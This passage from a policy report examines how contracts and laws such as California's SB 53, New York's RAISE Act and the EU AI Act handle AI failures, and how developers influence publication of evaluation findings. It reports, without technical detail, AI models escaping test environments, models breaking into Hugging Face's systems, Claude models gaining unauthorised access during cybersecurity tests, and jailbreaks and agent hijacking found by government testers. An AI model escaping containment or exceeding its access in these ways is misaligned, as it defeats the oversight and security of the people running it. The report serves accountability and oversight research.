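The duty also binds only the company, which in the accelerator case does not know what happened. The operator's employer answers to the department under its operating contract, and the laboratories have a separate system for reporting occurrences. The Genesis Mission terms in those contracts require urgent alerts for some events. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), for example, requires one if a change of ownership puts a participant under the direction of a country such as China or Russia. The sample funding agreement has the same rule and also requires immediate notice of a likely bankruptcy. The department could add AI failures to these events with another sentence or two.

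If the agreement doesn't require incident reports, a failure may first appear in a progress report, which must explain missed goals. The annual report is due within 90 days of the end of the reporting year, so the department might not learn about a failure in the first week of that year until almost 15 months later.

### Testing, logs and security incidents

The data use agreement between the laboratory and the company deals with AI more directly. Each must promptly tell the other about any security incident that affects AI artifacts such as models or data, and they must coordinate the repair. The sample does not define "security incident", which usually means that somebody has accessed, altered or stolen something without permission. A hacker who changed the accelerator agent's instructions would trigger the clause, but an agent that sent the wrong setting by itself probably would not, even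 if the magnets received the same current.

AI agents can blur this distinction. If the first company's agent broke into the second company's files on the shared platform, the agent would be the intruder, and the clause might well apply. But the first company would have to notify only the laboratory. The second company would have to learn of the break-in from the laboratory, under a different agreement.

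The partners must also carry out a "Responsible AI Plan" that follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. The framework recommends telling the people affected about errors as well as incidents, so the contract could indirectly cover some near misses. However, partners can follow a voluntary guide without adopting every recommendation. The plan would be a good place to define "failure" and name the people who must be told about one.

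Before the partners release a model or dataset that could enable serious harm, such as chemical weapons, they must assess its safety and conduct red-team testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The data use agreement does not require them to send the results to the department, and no particular result automatically blocks release. The clause offers little help to the chemist, who was using the model inside the laboratory with no release pending. If the partners later wanted to release a version adapted for planning syntheses, they would have to test it.

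The logging clause covers training, evaluation, data sources and model versions. The records must be good enough to reproduce results and support safety audits. An auditor could use them to compare the alloy model's training and test data, as the engineer did. They may be less useful for the accelerator, where the crucial record is the list of commands the agent sent during operation. The agreement does not require an audit, so the logs mainly help people who already suspect a problem.

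Fully open projects have no data use agreement, so their partners may have no contractual duty to run these tests or keep these logs.

### What the sample leaves out

The sample's reporting instructions, data use agreement and bridge agreements do not define an AI failure or include a category for near misses. An engineer who sees an agent behave strangely must decide whether the behaviour counts as damage, delay or a security incident before knowing whether to report it.

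The sample also sets no deadline in hours. "As soon as possible" can be stricter than a fixed limit, since a company that could report within an hour should do so. But it is harder to enforce, because the company can argue that it needed more time to understand the problem.

Finally, the reports go only to the department or the partner. Either could warn other users of the platform, but the contracts don't oblige them to.

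A short clause could fill most of these gaps. It might require the partners to report, within 72 hours, any AI system action that could have caused harm if a person or safeguard had not stopped it, and allow the department to send every user a summary. Choosing a threshold would be the hard part. If an agent sends 1,000 commands a day and a safety limit blocks 1 per cent of them, the partners could have to file ten reports a day, most of them trivial. A weekly count might be enough for routine blocks, with the 72-hour report kept for errors stopped only by luck or an alert operator.

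### California's SB 53

Laws can require partners to report an incident regardless of what they have agreed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which McGuireWoods (2025) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident, though some of the law's other duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

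Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the four kinds of incident that the act recognises. Three involve harm: people are hurt because someone tampers with or steals a model, people are hurt because a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophic risk materialises. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

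According to Mayer Brown (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 15 days run from discovery, they do not start if a company never hears about its agent's error.

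The report can be brief. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The last item shows that the act covers unreleased models. The act has no general exemption for research, so it covers a frontier model used only in a laboratory. A specialist model for alloys would almost certainly be too small to be covered.

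The laboratory has no duty under SB 53 if it merely uses another organisation's model. Its staff could still report voluntarily, because members of the public can submit confidential reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Their own secrecy obligations would still apply.

California protects trade secrets by exempting the reports from its public records law, according to the bill text published by Sidley. Officials may share a report with other agencies, including federal ones, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. This confidentiality makes reporting safer for a developer, but it may also keep rivals whose systems have the same flaw from learning anything useful.

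*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the act's protection for staff. The final version mainly protects a developer's employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover the accelerator operator or the chemist, because they work for the laboratory's contractor, and it probably does not cover the alloy engineer either.

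### The Hugging Face incident

The first prominent test of SB 53 was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. This is a reasonable reading of a law that depends heavily on injury and enormous losses, but it shows that AI models can break into another company's systems without triggering the duty to report.

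State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of grave harm, including cases where a model acted in ways that no user had requested. A duty based on increased risk can cover a near miss, unlike one based on injury. But developers and officials can disagree about how much the risk has to increase.

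*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident. This is weak evidence against the fear that reporting duties drive companies away. But a company already under public scrutiny has special reasons to ask for regulation, and a large company may find it easier to comply than its smaller rivals.

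Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The attorney general then sued the company in November. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), the suit concerns inadequate safeguards, not a failure to report. Other developers may still conclude that admitting an incident invites a lawsuit, because SB 53 gives no general immunity to developers that report one.

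California may widen the duty. In September the governor convened experts under State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to recommend changes. Their recommendations, announced in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include broader incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations do not change what developers must report now.

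### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and a newer Illinois law, all of which combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

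The main difference for a developer is that it will have only 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to tell the state, which is setting up an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. Since the amended act largely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident, the shorter deadline will lead developers to report serious incidents sooner without adding many reports of minor ones. However, a developer could gain time by being slow to decide that an incident qualifies.

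Developers may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, and New York's public records law has a general exemption for trade secrets that companies submit to agencies. Unlike California's law, the act does not have its own whistleblower protections, but staff can rely on the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report illegality or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The act exempts universities engaged in academic research, but a company's frontier model does not seem to become exempt just because a laboratory uses it for science.

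### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to fall into this category. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

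A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition also requires harm, but much less than California's definition of catastrophic risk does.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds deadlines. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks. The cybersecurity category may explain why OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident even though California did not require a report.

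The code also covers some events that have not caused harm. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable. A company may have to revise that report if a near miss or a newly discovered capability seriously undermines its explanation. This is the only one of these duties that explicitly covers near misses, though a minor error at one accelerator would hardly change a company's view of catastrophic risk.

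EU officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it may do little for an American employee in an American laboratory.

The act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model built only for the Genesis Mission would probably qualify for that exclusion. The first company's general-purpose model would not qualify if the company also sold it in Europe, even though the chemist used it only for research. The act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. In late 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027.

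### Federal pre-emption and published counts

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, the state duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, and Congress does not appear to have overridden them. In September 2026 the State of California was still complaining of "inaction by Congress". SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

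Nobody seems to have published an official count of reports under any of these laws. California's first annual summary is due by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and will contain only anonymised totals. The Governor of California has referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments, but many may have fallen below the reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face incident did. A low total in the first summary would therefore be weak evidence that AI systems rarely fail.

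*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. By that standard, a reporting threshold that excludes most failures is a serious weakness, because officials cannot learn from unreported incidents. But a very low threshold could make the important reports hard to find, and the paper identifies sorting incoming incident information as one of California's early design choices.

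### When a contract forbids a report

The bridge agreement bars each partner from disclosing properly marked protected data to third parties without written agreement, and has no express exception for disclosures required by law. Courts generally will not enforce a confidentiality promise when a statute requires disclosure. A developer that had a critical safety incident would therefore still have to report it.

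The reporting duty should rarely conflict severely with a technology transfer agreement, because the duty falls on the developer, which is free to disclose its own secrets. If the laboratory had marked the relevant log as protected, the developer could still give California the date of the incident, the reasons it is reportable and a short description without handing over the log.

A state law cannot compel anyone to release classified information, and it yields where it conflicts with the federal ban on disclosing a company's secrets obtained under a CRADA. SB 53 also contains an unusual exception where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. The Genesis Mission funding agreement is such a contract, but the bridge agreement probably is not, because the company signs it with the laboratory's operating contractor. The department could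 therefore weaken the state duty, perhaps unintentionally, by adding a strict secrecy clause to the funding agreement.

A statute overrides a confidentiality clause only for disclosures the statute requires. If a near miss falls below the reporting threshold, reporting it is voluntary, and a partner that discloses confidential data to do so may breach its contract. Narrow definitions of a reportable incident therefore limit both what a partner must report and when it is legally excused for breaching confidentiality.

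### The three cases under each regime

The table assumes that the first company has signed the EU code and that its agent and chemistry model are both based on a frontier model it also sells in Europe.

| | Accelerator near miss | Inflated alloy score | Toxic synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission sample | Probably no duty: no damage or serious delay | Duty to report: the model misses a project goal | No clear duty, but testing before any release |
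| SB 53 | No duty: nobody was hurt | No duty: the model is too small | No duty: advice alone has caused no harm |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duty, for the same reason | No duty, for the same reason | No duty, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act and code | No duty: no serious harm | No duty: not a model of this kind | No incident report, but perhaps a revised risk report |

The only clear duty to report concerns the alloy score, where the department's own money is at stake. The chemist's finding could matter far more, but most of these rules cover incidents that have already happened, and a model's ability to help with a toxic synthesis may not have harmed anyone yet. SB 53 does forbid a frontier developer from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so once the first company knew about the finding, it would have to be careful about claiming that its model could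 not help anyone make chemical weapons.

If the operator in the accelerator case had been slower and the current had put a technician in hospital, the company would owe the department a special status report as soon as possible. If the accident counted as a loss of control, a term that SB 53 does not define, the company would also have 15 days to tell California and, from 2027, 72 hours to tell New York. Under the EU code, it would have 15 days to report a serious injury. None of these reports would automatically go to the laboratory that was about to install the same agent.

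## Review before publication

When no law requires a report, other developers and the public usually learn about an AI failure only if somebody publishes it. Research contracts often let a partner read the draft before publication. The partner may catch a mistake or a confidential detail, but some contracts also let it delay or prevent the publication of a result it dislikes.

### Comment, delay, deletion and veto

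Suppose a scientist who works for the laboratory's contractor tests the second company's alloy model on alloys new to the model. The model scores 71 per cent, and the scientist writes a paper about the test. The company's power over the paper depends on which of four rights the contract gives it.

| Right | What the company may do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Send objections, which the scientist may reject | The score, on time |
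| Delay | Hold the paper back for a fixed period | The score, late |
| Delete | Remove confidential details | The score, perhaps without the evidence behind it |
| Veto | Forbid publication | Nothing |

These rights can overlap in practice. A delay with no end date may amount to a veto, which is the risk for members of the NIST consortium who have to wait for NIST to publish first. A right to delete confidential details also becomes a veto if the company is allowed to decide that the score itself is confidential. Even a right to comment gives the company time to prepare a reply, repair the model or consult its lawyers.

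### The Genesis Mission terms

Under both versions of the Department of Energy's sample bridge agreement, each side must let the other review a publication in advance. The reviewer has 30 days to send written objections "to be considered by the publishing Party", which does not have to accept them. The clause does not cover what happens if the reviewer never replies, but the publishing party can presumably go ahead after 30 days.

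The data use agreement is vaguer. It requires the parties to coordinate publications, releases and demonstrations to avoid disclosing protected, privacy-sensitive or export-controlled information. That purpose suggests that a company could not hold back a paper just because it was embarrassing. But coordinating could mean informing the partner or obtaining its agreement, and the clause sets no deadline.

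A separate line lets the parties publish benchmark results, such as the alloy model's score, "after review by both Parties", again with no deadline and no list of valid objections. This most naturally means that the company must have a chance to review the result, not that it must approve it. The drafters explicitly required written approval elsewhere, for using the other party's name in a press release or other promotion. Still, a company that never finished its review could argue that the laboratory was not yet free to publish. The laboratory could reply that the 30-day limit covers benchmark papers too.

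The disputes clause would not settle the argument quickly. The parties must try to agree and then go to a mediator, who normally cannot impose a decision. The clause does not specify whether the scientist has to wait in the meantime.

Another line forbids "safety-critical" claims based on the project's AI artifacts without appropriate validation and approvals. This could cover a warning that the accelerator agent is dangerous, since that is also a claim about safety, though the drafters probably had in mind claims that a model is safe enough for some use. The line does not specify who must approve such a warning.

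The company may have more power outside the review clauses. It can temporarily block publication of its own data by marking the data as protected, though a scientist who ran the test at the laboratory probably controls the score. But either side can end the bridge agreement with 30 days' notice. A company could send its objections and its termination notice on the same day, and a laboratory that needed the company's model for other work might soften the paper.

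The sample funding agreement gives the government a much clearer right to delay publication. A company that thinks its results may need classifying must submit them to the Department of Energy and restrict access while it waits for a response. The restriction lapses if the department does not respond within 30 days of receiving the results, or 90 days for certain nuclear information. The benchmark line could have included a similar time limit.

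### Limits on publication in drug trials

The best evidence on review rights comes from medicine, where companies pay hospitals and universities to test drugs. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined the protocols, or advance plans, of 647 randomised trials with industry involvement. Six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved these protocols between 2000 and 2003, and the researchers searched for the resulting publications up to April 2013.

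Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of those (86 per cent), the company had a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. Only 39 placed no limits on the investigators, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers could not see.

The 86 per cent figure combines trials in which a company could block publication with those in which it could only comment. Kasenda and colleagues tried to separate the two, but the wording was too ambiguous. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) tried to make this distinction in a smaller Danish study of 88 protocols, and found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

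The published papers rarely mentioned these limits. The researchers could read the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the resulting papers did not mention the agreement. Another 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions.

A company can also influence a paper when its employees are co-authors. In 77 per cent of the papers from industry-sponsored trials, at least one author was an industry employee. Journals normally expect every author to approve the final text, so an employee can object to it even if the agreement has no review clause. The same will be true of papers that laboratory and company scientists write together under the Genesis Mission.

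Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) asked US medical schools in 2004 which terms they would accept in contracts with trial sponsors. Of the 122 schools approached, 107 took part. About 85 per cent said they would reject a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. But half of the schools would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 41 per cent would let it forbid investigators to share data with third parties after the trial.

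These answers do not necessarily conflict with the restrictive protocols, because many of the protocols may have given companies only a right to comment. The two studies also covered different countries, and administrators' stated policies may be stricter than the contracts they sign.

A right to publish is less useful to researchers who cannot see all the data. *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE* summarises an earlier survey of how well contracts at 108 US medical schools met medical editors' standards. The median score for guaranteeing authors access to all the data from a multicentre trial was 1 per cent.

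Some researchers are not sure whether their contracts have restrictive confidentiality clauses. In *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials*, 56 per cent of 376 investigators with signed industry contracts said that all those contracts had such clauses, and 19 per cent were not sure. Among 262 investigators with signed contracts for trials without industry funding, the figures were 29 and 36 per cent.

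### Betty Dong and Nancy Olivieri

Companies have used such clauses in two well-known disputes. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing products. Synthroid's manufacturer paid for the study under a contract that forbade publication without the company's written consent. Dong found the four products equivalent, which threatened sales of Synthroid, an expensive brand.

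The company, by then part of Boots, argued that the study was badly flawed. The university looked into the complaints and found only minor problems. But in January 1995, Dong withdrew a paper that the medical journal *JAMA* had accepted, because Boots had threatened to sue and the university would not promise to defend the case. Company scientists published their own analysis of the data and reached the opposite conclusion. *JAMA* published Dong's paper in 1997, after the company's new owner dropped its objection.

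Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, ran trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body, with support from its manufacturer, Apotex. In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients and wanted to tell them. Apotex ended the trials and warned of legal action if she told them. It argued that she had misinterpreted the data and that other experts disagreed with her. She informed the patients anyway and published her findings in 1998.

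An inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers supported Olivieri in 2001. Regulators approved deferiprone for some patients in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011. The approvals lend some support to the company's view of the drug, but they do not justify trying to stop a doctor from warning patients.

Both companies may have sincerely believed that the researcher was wrong. If they had held only a right to comment, they could have made that case in a published reply and let readers judge. A contractual veto lets a company decide whether evidence against its own product is published at all.

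### How often sponsors delay or suppress results

Famous disputes cannot show how common the problem is. In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science*, Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) surveyed 2,167 US scientists. About a fifth had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and more than a quarter of that group said they did so partly to slow the spread of undesired results. Scientists with industry research ties were more likely to report delays, though many delays were for patent applications.

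*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) found stronger signs of suppression by comparing 74 trials in the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the published literature. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers had published all but one of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 remained unpublished and 11 appeared in papers that made the results look positive. The comparison does not show whether companies, authors or journals were responsible.

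Neither study isolates the effect of a review clause, though Kasenda and colleagues come closest. They found that researchers published 61 per cent of the trials with restrictive agreements and 72 per cent of those without restrictions. But only 39 trials had no restrictions, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Most of those 39 were also investigator-sponsored, so they may have differed in other ways. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether a company had used its rights. Restrictive clauses were clearly common and poorly disclosed, but these figures don't show how many results they kept from the public.

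### METR's agreements with AI developers

Outside evaluators of AI models negotiate similar terms. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced models could cause catastrophes, now publishes its reviews with a statement about the developer's redaction rights.

Some of METR's earlier agreements required a company's approval before it could publish a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The four companies had no right to approve that report, but they could redact confidential material and withdraw without a public announcement.

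A company that quietly withdraws from an evaluation can mislead readers much as a veto would. If an evaluator began with five companies and the one with the weakest safeguards dropped out, the report would cover only the other four, and readers would not know that a fifth had taken part.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made some minor changes after hearing the company's comments, but kept their conclusions.

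Anthropic considered there to be a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning aims that their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and these made the reviewers think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of this judgment but could not check it against the examples.

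Anthropic allowed this criticism to be published even though it could have blocked it. This is little evidence of how often developers use a veto, because a blocked review would never appear.

METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

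The review also let readers compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

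Evaluators can also publish a record of how a review changed. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February risk report, it released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that the risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover failures too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR later came across transcripts the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts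 and found no other case as severe.

### What carries over from medicine

Drug companies and AI developers both need good results to sell a product, so they have similar reasons to influence publication. Both can also refuse to work again with researchers who embarrass them. Dong accepted the publication clause before anyone knew the results, when it may have looked harmless. A laboratory will have the same problem if it waits until a test has gone badly to negotiate its right to publish.

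AI evaluators may be in a weaker position than Dong, who had her own data. An evaluator who can reach a model only through the developer's servers sees only what the developer allows. Delay also matters more for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months. Synthroid was still on sale when Dong's paper appeared, but a warning about an AI model that comes a year late may describe one that few people still use.

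Medicine also has better independent records than AI. Ethics committees held the protocols that Kasenda and colleagues read, and the FDA held the unpublished trial results. The Department of Energy will hold copies of its partners' agreements, but the sample agreement does not require companies to send the department every test result. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to repeat either study for AI.

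The most important difference is that an AI finding can itself be dangerous, as the chemist's is. This is a good reason to give someone the right to delete details.

But companies also redact for commercial reasons. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers five redactions, of which Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. If the developer alone decides which details are hazardous, readers cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

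### Minimum terms for access and publication

Kasenda and colleagues report that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises authors to avoid contracts that interfere with their access to a study's data or their freedom to publish. Kasenda and colleagues accept short delays, for instance while a company applies for a patent, but not permanent suppression. Editors can enforce the committee's standard by refusing papers. Refusal would deter AI companies less, because they often announce results on their own websites.

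Proposals for AI differ on how much the public should see. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that an evaluator's verdict is not enough. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so nobody can develop sound safety standards from judgements outsiders cannot examine.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for a compromise on access to safety evidence, some of which the company says could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess. This arrangement solves much of the access problem, but the public cannot see the underlying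 evidence and still has to trust the evaluator's reading of it.

The Department of Energy could combine these ideas in a short clause that keeps the 30-day limit, applies it to benchmark results, and gives the author the final decision. A partner could remove only hazardous details and data that is protected, private or export-controlled, and someone independent of the partner would decide which details were hazardous. The author would disclose in the paper that material had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

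The clause should also state that review does not delay urgent warnings. A private message to the laboratory that is about to install the accelerator agent is probably not a publication, so the contractor would not have to wait 30 days to send it. But a cautious lawyer might still advise waiting unless the contract is explicit.

Under such a clause, the chemist could publish the model's version, the general kind of help it gave and the seriousness of the risk, but not the synthesis. Even these details might reveal too much if naming the type of chemical showed readers what to ask the model. In that case, the chemist could tell the developer and government specialists immediately, and publish after the developer had blocked that kind of answer. The delay would need a review date, because otherwise a developer that never fixed the model could keep the finding secret indefinitely.

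## Dangerous capabilities found in government testing

Publishing the details of a dangerous capability, such as the chemist's synthesis, can spread it, whereas disclosing an error usually limits the damage. The developer may also be reluctant to remove the capability because it can have legitimate uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them.

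Developers therefore add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. A method of getting past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. A developer can often block a particular jailbreak quickly, but the model keeps the ability, and another jailbreak may expose it. Government testers look for both dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They sometimes know things that a developer does not, such as which facts about nuclear weapons are secret, and they can warn the developer without telling the public.

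### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

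The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and later renegotiated the agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do without first finding a jailbreak. Experts from other agencies may take part. Unlike the NIST consortium's 2023 template, the agreements cover national security tests of specific models, including in classified settings.

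Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs". NIST calls the three newer documents simply "agreements". Their legal form matters because under a typical memorandum of understanding, a developer could stop supplying models without breaching a contract. Under a CRADA, the statute would forbid CAISI to disclose the developer's trade secrets and let it withhold test results for up to five years.

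The government has not published the agreements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether they allow a developer to veto a report, CAISI to warn a rival whose model has the same weakness, or other officials to use the findings against the developer. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI cannot order developers to fix problems.

### Weaknesses found in 2025

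In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that American and British government testers had found in their systems. CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, and found two security flaws. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other defences, but the testers then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

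Government testers found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models missed them. One was a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request. Anthropic then redesigned its safeguards to address that whole class of attack.

Both companies had good reason to cooperate, because the testers had found weaknesses that the companies wanted to fix and could then safely describe in general terms. A developer may be less willing to disclose an ability that it cannot remove without making its product worse. The companies wrote these public accounts themselves, so the accounts do not show how many findings remained private or unfixed.

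### The June 2026 order and the publication halt

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, created another route for testing. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers released them to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The order states that it is not meant to create a licensing requirement.

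The assessment concerns cyber capabilities, so the chemist's finding about a toxic synthesis would not by itself bring a model within the order. The framework may be broader. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. The order does not name a role for the Department of Energy in the framework, even though the department owns laboratories that test AI.

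The order also set up a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, to confirm software flaws and distribute repairs. If an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the people who can fix it may therefore hear about it. There is no equivalent channel for reporting dangerous abilities in the models themselves. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to.

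A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the order. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The newspaper expected CAISI to continue testing and share its results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

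Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to the White House, asking the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published findings help other researchers, and noted that CAISI had publicly reported serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The security concern is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but a weaker reason to withhold a general warning that a model is easy to hijack, because users need that warning to protect themselves. The halt may also have weakened CAISI's influence over developers. If CAISI cannot order repairs, the prospect of a critical public report is one of the few ways it can pressure them.

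CAISI had still not resumed publishing by early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

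### Requests for the framework

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. A developer outside that group cannot easily tell which test results would bring its model under the framework.

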